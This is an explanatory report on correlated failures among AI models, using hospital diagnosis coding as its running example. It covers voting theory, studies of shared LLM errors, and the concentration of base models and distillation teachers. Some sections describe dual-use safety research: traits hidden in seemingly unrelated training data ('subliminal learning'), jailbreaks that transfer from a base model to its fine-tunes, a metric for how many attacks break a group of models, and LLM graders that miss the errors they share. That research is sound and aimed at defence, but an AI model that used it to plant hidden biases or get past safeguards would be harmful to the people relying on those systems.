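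Eckhardt and Lee calculated what this could mean for a safety-critical system. They imagined programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. On nearly 99% of inputs, no program fails, and even on the hardest inputs only one program in ten does. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take seventeen such programs, but an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently would think five were enough.

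Voting can even make things worse. If 60% of models get a certain diagnosis wrong, a vote among three of them is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among a hundred is wrong almost every time.

A partial remedy is to make the versions different on purpose. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. When inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, the programs fail together less often. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, showed that a system combining such programs could in theory be more reliable than if they failed independently, provided each method tended to succeed where the other failed. A hospital might get some of this benefit by pairing a language model with a program that looks up diagnoses in a catalogue. It would probably get less from two language models trained on much the same text.

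### How a better shared model can leave its users worse off

Sharing an algorithm creates a risk that everyone fails at once, but it can also do harm even when nothing goes wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) identified this second harm in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, which studied firms that compete to hire from the same pool of candidates.

Suppose two hospitals are each hiring a surgeon from the same three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. Each hospital ranks the applicants, and a coin toss decides which hospital chooses first. The other hires the highest remaining applicant on its own list. Each hospital has a panel that puts the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. Both can also buy the same algorithm, which puts the excellent applicant first 70% of the time.

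Each hospital has a 44% chance of hiring the excellent surgeon if both use their own panels, and a 42.5% chance if both use the algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but when it ranks the excellent applicant last, neither hospital hires them. With separate panels, the second hospital often spots someone the first has overlooked.

If only one hospital uses the algorithm, its chance is 50.5% and the other's is 40.5%. Each does better with the algorithm than with its panel, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off. Both would gain from sharing the algorithm if it put the excellent applicant first more than 76% of the time.

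Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version for two firms under two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the second candidate on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, no matter how accurate the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose to use even though both would be better off without it.

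The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. In one common model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In another, with fifteen candidates, a firm is better off using the same ranking as its competitor than an equally accurate independent one. The losses can also be small. In an example with two firms and three candidates, the shared algorithm lowered the total quality of those hired by about 4%. In one with three firms, it lowered each firm's average result from 0.552 to 0.551.

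Later work is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a hiring market can lose in this way, and concludes that the overall risk does not seem serious in the markets it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) simulated a shared system that averages the estimates each firm would have made separately. This system performed best, slightly better than separate models and clearly better than a single ordinary shared model. A shared service can therefore draw on diverse estimates, but an outage would still affect all its customers at once.

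The result matters for the remedy mainly where users compete for something scarce, such as good employees or reliable borrowers. Hospitals that code tumours do not compete in this way, because one hospital's correct coding does not prevent another from coding correctly. A more accurate shared model therefore improves their coding in an ordinary month.

### What several models can learn from one dataset

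The ten hospitals might try to avoid shared mistakes by training ten models on one pool of records. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this approach can make it unlikely that models answering yes-or-no questions are all wrong about the same person. It finds that the answer depends on why the models make mistakes.

All the models can fail together if their training data lack a relevant case. Suppose one patient in a thousand has an unusual form of a disease, and the hospitals train their models on 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that none of these records shows the unusual form. If so, all ten models may miss it, and training a hundred more on the same records would not help. To reduce the chance of such a gap to 1%, the hospitals need about 4,600 records, and for 0.1% about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method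 needs an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance that all the models fail on a given person to γ.

In other cases, the data are good enough and the mistake comes from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers a model starts with. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers may then correct it. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the training method is stable, which means that with the same random numbers it would usually give the same answer about this person after training on a different sample. Let *q* be the chance that a single model is wrong about the person, which must be below one half, and let ρ be the chance that the answer changes with the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − √ρ, the data are such that the chance of all *k* models being wrong is at most

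(2*q* + √ρ)^*k*

If *q* is 3% and ρ is 0.01%, the limit for ten models is 0.07¹⁰, or about 3 in a trillion. But this limit holds for only 99% of possible datasets. For the remaining 1%, the theorem gives no limit, and all ten models could be wrong. An unlucky dataset is a common cause of error that the hospitals cannot remove by training more models.

Such stable training methods also need a lot of data. With only a few models, dividing the data and training each model on a separate part is usually more efficient. Each model is then likely to be less accurate because it trains on less data, but the models no longer share the gaps in a single sample. Hospitals that train on their own patients' records already divide the data this way. They lose the benefit if they all train on the same public catalogue, as the Mainz researchers did for part of their data.

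Cohen and colleagues show that if the quality of a base model depends partly on chance, models fine-tuned from the same base fail together at least as often as models with separate bases. The mathematics is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee, with a bad base model in place of a hard input.

### Redundancy and division of labour

A hospital with three models that all code diagnoses has redundancy, because if one fails the others can do the work. Specialisation by itself provides only division of labour, in which one model codes diagnoses, another sorts letters and a third takes dictation.

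Suppose a hospital uses one general-purpose model for all three tasks, and the model fails in 1% of months. The hospital then replaces it with three independent specialised models that each fail in 3% of months. It will almost never lose all three tasks at once, but it will lose at least one in 8.7% of months. The other models cannot take over, because a model that codes tumours cannot sort letters. If the tasks form a chain, in which the coding model reads the notes that the dictation model writes, a failure in dictation also stops the coding, so the whole process can be less reliable than it was with one model.

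Redundancy would help more with any one task. If the hospital has two independent coding models and either can do the work alone, it has no working model in only 0.09% of months. Two models are enough for outages, which are easy to notice, but wrong codes are harder to deal with because someone still has to work out which model is right when they disagree. With three models, the hospital can take a majority vote. If each model is wrong on about 3% of diagnoses, independently of the others, at least two are wrong on about 0.26% of diagnoses. If a third of their errors are common to all three, that figure rises about fourfold to 1.1%, still well below the 3% for a single model.

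Full redundancy for three tasks would take at least six models, or nine if the models for each task vote. It would be cheaper to keep one general-purpose model as a fallback for all the specialised ones. The hospital would then depend on a large supplier only when one of its own models was down.

Neighbouring hospitals could also provide redundancy. If ten hospitals use ten different coding models and one model fails, that hospital could send its diagnoses to another, provided that data-protection rules allow it and the other hospital's model can process the records. Without such an arrangement, the nine working models don't help the hospital whose model has failed.

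## Whether different models make the same mistakes

The second premise of the remedy is that small specialised models would fail independently. Researchers have tested something close to this by giving many language models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Models from different companies make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance, and the overlap is greater among more accurate models. There is less evidence about small models, and very little about specialised ones.

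### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The Hugging Face data has 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from HELM, which Stanford University runs, has 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions.

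Good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. On HELM, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. A customer who kept one as a fallback for the other would have had some protection against outages but almost none against wrong answers.

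In a third test, 20 models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves and counted any difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, which would make ten models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That correlation is probably too high, because any mistake in a human rating would look like the same error in every model.

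Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a pair of models changes the pair's agreement on wrong answers when the other features stay the same. The table gives their estimates in percentage points. A model with accuracy one standard deviation above average is more accurate than roughly five-sixths of the sample.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
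| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
| Both one standard deviation above average in accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Sizes one standard deviation further apart | −2.2 | No data |

Buying models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only a little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different makers and architectures chose the same wrong option about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

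Shared mistakes also weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to mark other models' answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked as correct any wrong answer that it would have given too. If a hospital uses one language model to assign tumour codes and a second to check them, the check will miss the errors that both models make.

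### Shared flaws or hard questions

Models might share mistakes just because some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee argued for ordinary programs. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested this on data from the same two leaderboards. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then checked whether the models still agreed more than those estimates predicted. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

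This does not show that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same flaw, the questions that expose it look hard, and the method attributes the errors to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated. Their similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a complicated enough account of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

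Jo and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right for HELM. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more varied models, difficulty did not explain all of the similarity. The models there formed two clusters, which matched their families and developers better than the subjects they were good at.

When a hospital's models all miscode the same tumour, the solution depends on the cause. If the errors come from shared training, hospitals can reduce them by using different base models and different data. Cases that are hard for any language model need a different method, such as a catalogue lookup, or a person.

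### Forecasts and trades

Shared errors also appear when models make judgements under uncertainty. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were known, but the prompts did not reveal them. The three models came from rival companies and are all now out of date. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

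The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines a model's error as the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because their errors would be identical on every question. Some of the correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human figures come from a different study. But the models did share at least one real flaw, since all three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

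Spiro also checked whether human forecasters on Metaculus had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch showed no clear sign of this, though a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied how seven models traded in 64 scenarios that varied a share's price, its true value and the views of analysts. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so agreement on such trades is harmless. Ross and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, and measured how closely the remainders moved together.

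The remainders were more strongly correlated between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model, so even a very large group would reduce it only about as much as two independent models would.

Ross and colleagues detected no effect from two models having the same provider, and they conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation. Their evidence is weak, because at most four of their 21 pairs shared a provider. Kim and colleagues studied far more pairs and found a small effect.

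Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As they replaced more of the random traders with copies of the model, the price followed the share's true value more closely. The copies' similar behaviour was useful here because they were all responding to correct information.

False information reversed the result. In every round, each copy of the model read eight comments falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. With no random traders left, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested in this way, moved the price in the right direction in only 42% of its trades. With harmless comments, all three models had always moved it in the right direction.

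Each simulated market in this experiment used only one model, so the experiment does not test whether diversity would help. A mixture of models might have done just as badly, since all three treated the comments as credible to some extent. A false input that every model receives can by itself make them fail together. If a national catalogue of tumour codes contained an error, ten unrelated coding models that relied on it could all make the same mistake.

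### What shared errors mean for job applicants

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, every firm had the same job to fill and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If all the firms used one model, they would reject the same 75% of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any firm. When 20 firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got no interview.

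Using different models therefore prevented most of the universal rejections, but far more remained than if the models' decisions had been independent. Some of the remaining rejections may have been deserved, because a few applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

A second simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each, and let applicants choose between offers. Firms hired the best people when each used the newest model from one of five companies. These models were more alike than randomly chosen models but also more accurate, and the accuracy mattered more. Among the arrangements that used language models, the worst for firms was all sharing one randomly chosen model.

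Applicants who found a job did best on average under that shared model. The number of vacancies was fixed, so a shared model did not reduce how many people were hired. It concentrated the offers on fewer applicants, who could then pick the firm they liked most. It also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one when firms ranked at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms shared a model.

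Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, found less reason to worry about people being rejected everywhere. They tested 50 models, including open ones with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters, on six prediction tasks with four prompts. The models were similar, but they rarely all decided against the same person. A single model's predictions also varied somewhat with the prompt. The findings may differ from Kim and colleagues' partly because each firm in that study rejected three-quarters of applicants, which makes rejection by every firm much more likely.

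### Whether small models make different mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models have more mistakes in common. Smaller and weaker models should therefore have fewer. The researchers sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band.

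Their measure builds on a simpler one called error consistency:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Error consistency counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability a model gives each option. Models' similarity by this measure rose strongly with their accuracy.

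They doubt that hard questions explain the trend, because the models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Jo and colleagues included this measure in their reanalysis and found that difficulty accounted for much of the similarity, so it is still unclear how much of the trend difficulty explains.

Weak models are less similar to each other because they guess more often, and random guesses rarely match. But they can still fail together more often than accurate models, because each makes more mistakes. Suppose two accurate models are each wrong on 5% of diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. Both are wrong on 2.6% of diagnoses. Two weaker models that are each wrong on 15%, with a correlation of only 0.2, are both wrong on 4.8%, nearly twice as often.

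Being small does not seem to make a model's mistakes more distinctive either. In Kim and colleagues' data, size had almost no effect on agreement once they held accuracy fixed. Models that differed in size agreed only slightly less than models of similar size. Kim and colleagues took their models from the 500 most accurate on the leaderboard, so these findings may not apply to the weakest small models.

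The remedy requires small models that are accurate enough to replace general-purpose ones, but in these tests accurate models shared more of their mistakes. If small models keep improving, they may lose some of their current diversity.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small general models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had to choose between a true and a false answer to questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

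Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. The same-model correlation was below 1 because a model's answers vary randomly from run to run. Ten copies of one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent models, and ten models with the between-family correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2. Using different base models clearly helps, but most of the overlap remains. The overlap may be smaller on ordinary tasks, since these questions were chosen for their tempting wrong answers.

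Begin and colleagues blame much of the similarity on preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In one family of 8-billion-parameter models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. But these figures compare copies of the same model, so the increase may show only that the training made the model more consistent, which is usually good. It does not show that preference optimisation makes different companies' models more alike.

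### Specialised models

None of these studies compares specialised models with general ones of equal accuracy, which is the comparison needed to test the second premise. Specialised models might share fewer mistakes, because hospitals can train them on different records and don't have to use language models at all. But they might share just as many if the same rare tumours and badly worded letters are hard for all of them.

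The nearest evidence comes from another experiment by Goel and colleagues. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, for particular language tasks. They then trained three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on these specialists' answers. Across 15 tasks, the specialists were right 79.2% of the time on average. The larger models were right 75.1% of the time before this training and 82.5% afterwards.

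The students improved most on tasks where their original mistakes were least like their teacher's. Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the correct answers, to see how good they could become without a specialist's help. These models still got some questions wrong that the specialists got right. The students taught by specialists answered 42% of those questions correctly.

Small specialised models can therefore answer correctly where a larger model errs, even one trained for the same task. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to use a specialised model and a general one as checks on each other. But the two kinds of model differed in accuracy as well as in specialisation, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

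*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models that performed about equally well overall still gave different predictions, with the disagreements concentrated on particular patients. A hospital could run two models and send the cases on which they disagree to a doctor, but it would still miss cases where both models make the same mistake.

A direct test of the premise would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect coding models from ten hospitals, along with several general-purpose models of similar accuracy, and run them all on the same diagnoses with known codes. They could then compare how often two hospital models were wrong on the same diagnosis with how often two general-purpose models were.

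### When models learn from one another's output

Shared mistakes can also build up over time. If doctors use models to draft notes and developers train the next models on those notes, errors can pass from one generation of models to the next. Researchers have found that a model trained repeatedly on its own output gets worse, a process called model collapse.

Hodel and West (*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, 2025) tested whether having several models would slow this down. They started with identical copies of a very small language model (125 million parameters) and divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. After training on its share, each copy generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the copies for the next round of training. After each of the ten rounds, they measured how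 well the models predicted real text that was not in their training data.

A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started badly and improved. Four models did best on average over all ten rounds.

More models were not always better because the total amount of text was fixed. With sixteen models, each had only a sixteenth of the text to learn from, which hurt most in the first round, when the text was real. In later rounds, having more models helped. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text much like its own output, but can still learn from the output of models trained on different material. They also suggest that once the text has become poor enough, training on less of it does less harm.

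The best number of models therefore rose with the number of rounds, and it also rose with the size of the models. For models of 350 million parameters, using sixteen worked best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences, but having several models still helped.

Hodel and West's experiment is only loosely relevant to the ten hospitals. Its models were far smaller than those in practical use, and the text was divided at random, so each copy had a different sample but no speciality. Hodel and West also measured the models' average quality, not how often they failed together. Their result still suggests that hospitals should be wary of dividing a limited set of records among too many models, especially if the hospitals can keep training on notes that people have written or corrected.

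## Shared base models and teachers behind small models

A hospital that fine-tunes a small model usually starts from a base model that thousands of other organisations have also downloaded. It may then train that model on answers from a large "teacher" model that many of them also use. A thousand hospitals could therefore each have their own model, all derived from the same few base models and teachers. How independent the hospitals' models are depends on how few of these sources there are and how many of their weaknesses survive further training.

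### A few families of base models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face and counted the new fine-tunes and other adaptations uploaded each month. In February 2026, 69% of these used a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family and 11% used one from Meta's Llama family. Google's Gemma had held about 10% over the previous year. Two adaptations picked at random from that February would both be based on Qwen 48% of the time.

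The leading family changes quickly. Mistral, a French company, supplied the base for 57% of new adaptations in December 2023, and Llama for 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share was only 1% in January 2024. The models already in use therefore come from a wider mix of families than the new ones, but hospitals that choose a base model in the same year will tend to choose the same family.

About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen models accounted for 44% of those downloads.

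These shares are only a rough guide to how far a fault would spread. They cover only public uploads, and a hospital would rarely publish a model trained on patient records. They also leave out simple classifiers and adaptations of less prominent base models, and including these would show more variety. Each family also contains many models. The Qwen3 generation alone has 66, and a fault in one may not be present in the rest.

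Models of different sizes from one developer can derive from the same larger model. Mistral's Ministral 3 models have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Mistral made all three by cutting down a model with 24 billion parameters and training the smaller versions to imitate it. Two hospitals that chose different sizes would therefore still be using models with a common origin.

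A specialised model's purpose does not show which model it was built from. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from, lists the descendants of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, including a model for clinical text, a Romanian chatbot and a spell-checker for a food database. Their makers have no obvious reason to consult each other, but if the Mistral model handles some kind of text badly, all three may do so too.

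### Shared teachers

Counts of base models don't show which teachers a model learned from. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as derived from another only if it inherits the other's parameters. Lambert and Brand rely on a label that records the base model. Neither approach counts a student as a teacher's descendant if it learned from the teacher's answers but started from different parameters.

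DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach both Qwen and Llama models. By May 2026, one built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had 24.7 million downloads, and one built on a Llama model with 70 billion had 4.6 million. Sorting by base model would put these two in different families, although R1 taught both.

Other developers use Anthropic's models as teachers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have trained open models from five developers on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5.

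Distillation may be much more common than anyone has disclosed. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, reported the Chinese foreign ministry's denial. If the agencies are right, a hospital that keeps a Chinese model as a fallback for an American one is less protected against shared mistakes than the models' separate origins suggest.

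### What passes from ancestor to descendant

Common ancestry matters because fine-tuning often leaves a base model's weaknesses in place. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested five fine-tuned versions of each of several base models. Inputs that defeated a base model's safeguards worked significantly better on its fine-tuned versions than inputs developed on unrelated models did.

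An attacker could therefore prepare by studying only the public base model, without touching the hospital's version until the attack itself. Tan and colleagues also developed a defence that reduces the inherited weakness without making the fine-tuned model worse at its task. Their experiments tested deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often ordinary errors, such as misreading a drug name, survive fine-tuning.

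#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, they instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

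Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student had different base models. A shared base and a shared teacher are therefore riskier together. A teacher might in principle pass on a bias towards one company's drugs to a hospital's model in the same way, and nobody would find it by reading the training data.

The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment, mainly with small Qwen and Gemma models. Traits passed to the student when the researchers trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), but not when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect was usually strongest when LoRA added a moderate number of parameters.

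To show the teacher's preference, the student also needed the same standing instructions in use as in training. In one test, researchers trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. The students mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers with the instructions from training and in 13% without any instructions, which was close to the 9% for the model before training.

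Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. But hospitals could easily meet the conditions for it, because low-rank adaptation is a popular way to fine-tune on modest hardware and a model with one job may well get the same instructions every time. Cloud and colleagues' evidence suggests that a hospital can avoid the problem by taking its teacher and its base model from different families, although the student will still pick up any mistakes in the teacher's answers.

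### How many attacks it takes to break a group

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a group of models has the same weaknesses. They count how many different attacks someone would need to break the group, where an attack is an input altered to make a model misbehave. Their measure, Systemic Adversarial Robustness, is

(smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of the models) / (number of models in the group)

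A model counts as broken if at least one of the attacks works on it. If no set of attacks can break the chosen share of models, the score is 1, the maximum. A shorter name for this score is "group robustness".

Suppose six hospitals have models A to F, and only three attacks are possible:

- Attack 1 breaks A, B and C.
- Attack 2 breaks D, E and F.
- Attack 3 breaks B, C, D and E.

Attacks 1 and 2 together break all six models, but no single attack does, so the group robustness is 2/6, or 0.33. Attack 3 alone is enough to break four of the six, so the score for breaking only four is 1/6, or 0.17. If each model had been vulnerable to a different attack, breaking all six would have taken six attacks and the score would have been 1. Every model has a weakness in both cases, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference.

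Nobody can list every possible attack on a real model, so the researchers estimate the minimum. They look for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search for the rest. In the example, they would choose attack 3 first. Models A and F would then each need another attack, giving an estimate of 3/6, although the true score is 2/6.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that the estimated number of attacks is at most

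1 + ln(τ)/α

times the true minimum, where τ is the number of models to break. The search is imperfect, and α measures how good it is. An α of 0.5 means that each attack it finds breaks at least half as many of the remaining models as the best possible attack would. With a perfect search (α = 1) and six models to break, the estimate could be up to 2.8 times too high. Since nobody can observe α in practice, real groups may be easier to break than the published scores suggest.

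#### Image classifiers

The researchers first used the measure on three groups of twenty small models that recognise handwritten digits. Models in the first group differed only in the random numbers their training started from. Models in the second group also differed in how they were trained and which samples of the data were used, and models in the third group differed in their design as well. The third group was substantially harder to break than the other two.

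Variety may not be the whole explanation, because the models in the third group were also slightly more accurate, at 99.2% on average compared with 98.0% and 98.3%. Ten hospitals that fine-tune one base model on their own records most resemble the second group. Their models vary even less in one respect, since they all start from the same parameters.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then trained the twenty most varied models on labels from a single teacher. After that, it took substantially fewer attacks to break 85% of the group, although individual models were about as hard to break as before. This is their best evidence that a shared teacher makes models' weaknesses more alike, because a drop in individual robustness cannot explain the result.

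#### Language models

The next test used ten small language models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. After they trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, group robustness fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%.

Two further groups of models were trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. One group had five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers estimated how many attacks it would take to make the models comply. The table shows the average estimates.

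| Attacks needed to break | Before training | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Half of the six | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| All eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the eight | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The group of eight began with a higher score for breaking every model than the group of six, 0.68 compared with 0.54, because its base models were more varied. One round of training on a shared teacher erased this advantage, bringing both groups to 0.51. A second round harmed the group of six much more than the group of eight.

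Shared weaknesses probably explain only part of the falls. Group robustness also drops when individual models become easier to break, for instance when one that used to resist every attack no longer does. The six models initially had no safety training, so they may have avoided some harmful answers only because they were bad at answering requests in general. Learning from a capable teacher would have removed that protection.

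A useful comparison would be a group in which each model learned from a different teacher. If that group's robustness fell just as far, the cause would be the extra training, not the shared teacher. Until someone runs that comparison, the language-model results are weaker evidence than those from the image classifiers.

### American products built on Chinese models

Customers can't avoid models that share a base model or teacher if they don't know what their models are made from. In November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published an inquiry into American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry's scope included the models' origins, their training data and whether their developers had distilled American models without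 permission.

The inquiry examined three companies. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the holiday rental company Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

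The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its own-brand model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that Anysphere later confirmed it was Kimi. Before then, a customer who kept Composer 2 as a fallback for another tool built on Kimi could not have known that both might have the same faults.

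The chairs called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the inquiry does not measure how common such products are.

In their foreword for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue that models will be harder to trace than equipment, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

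DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had also paid nothing to Chinese developers. Both companies keep their copies of the models whatever the developers do, so their main risk is a fault or hidden weakness in the models.

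*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main remedies among the chairmen's twelve recommendations. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that would help buyers identify the models inside a product.

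None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. Airbnb had told CNBC in July that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to the business website Enterprise DNA. In August, while the inquiry was still under way, Chinese industry experts told a state-run newspaper that the questions to DoorDash were politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

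The risk of simultaneous failure depends more on how many different base models companies use than on who controls them, which is the chairs' main worry. If all American companies moved from Qwen to one new American family, they would be as exposed to a common fault as before. A bill of materials would be more useful for reducing this risk, but it would need to list teachers as well as base models. Otherwise, a Qwen model and a Llama model that both learned from R1 would look unrelated.

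### What separate ancestry would take

Ten hospitals' models would have fully separate ancestry only if each had its own base model, pretrained on its own data, and no two learned from the same teacher. Tan and colleagues call training a large language model from scratch "prohibitively expensive". Almost no hospital could afford to train the biggest models, but the computing for a small one costs much less.

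A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 707 billion tokens, the amount NYU Langone used for Lang1, would therefore need about 3 × 10²² operations. If a rented processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the training would take about 21,000 processor-hours and cost about $60,000. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, would cost about $1.3 million.

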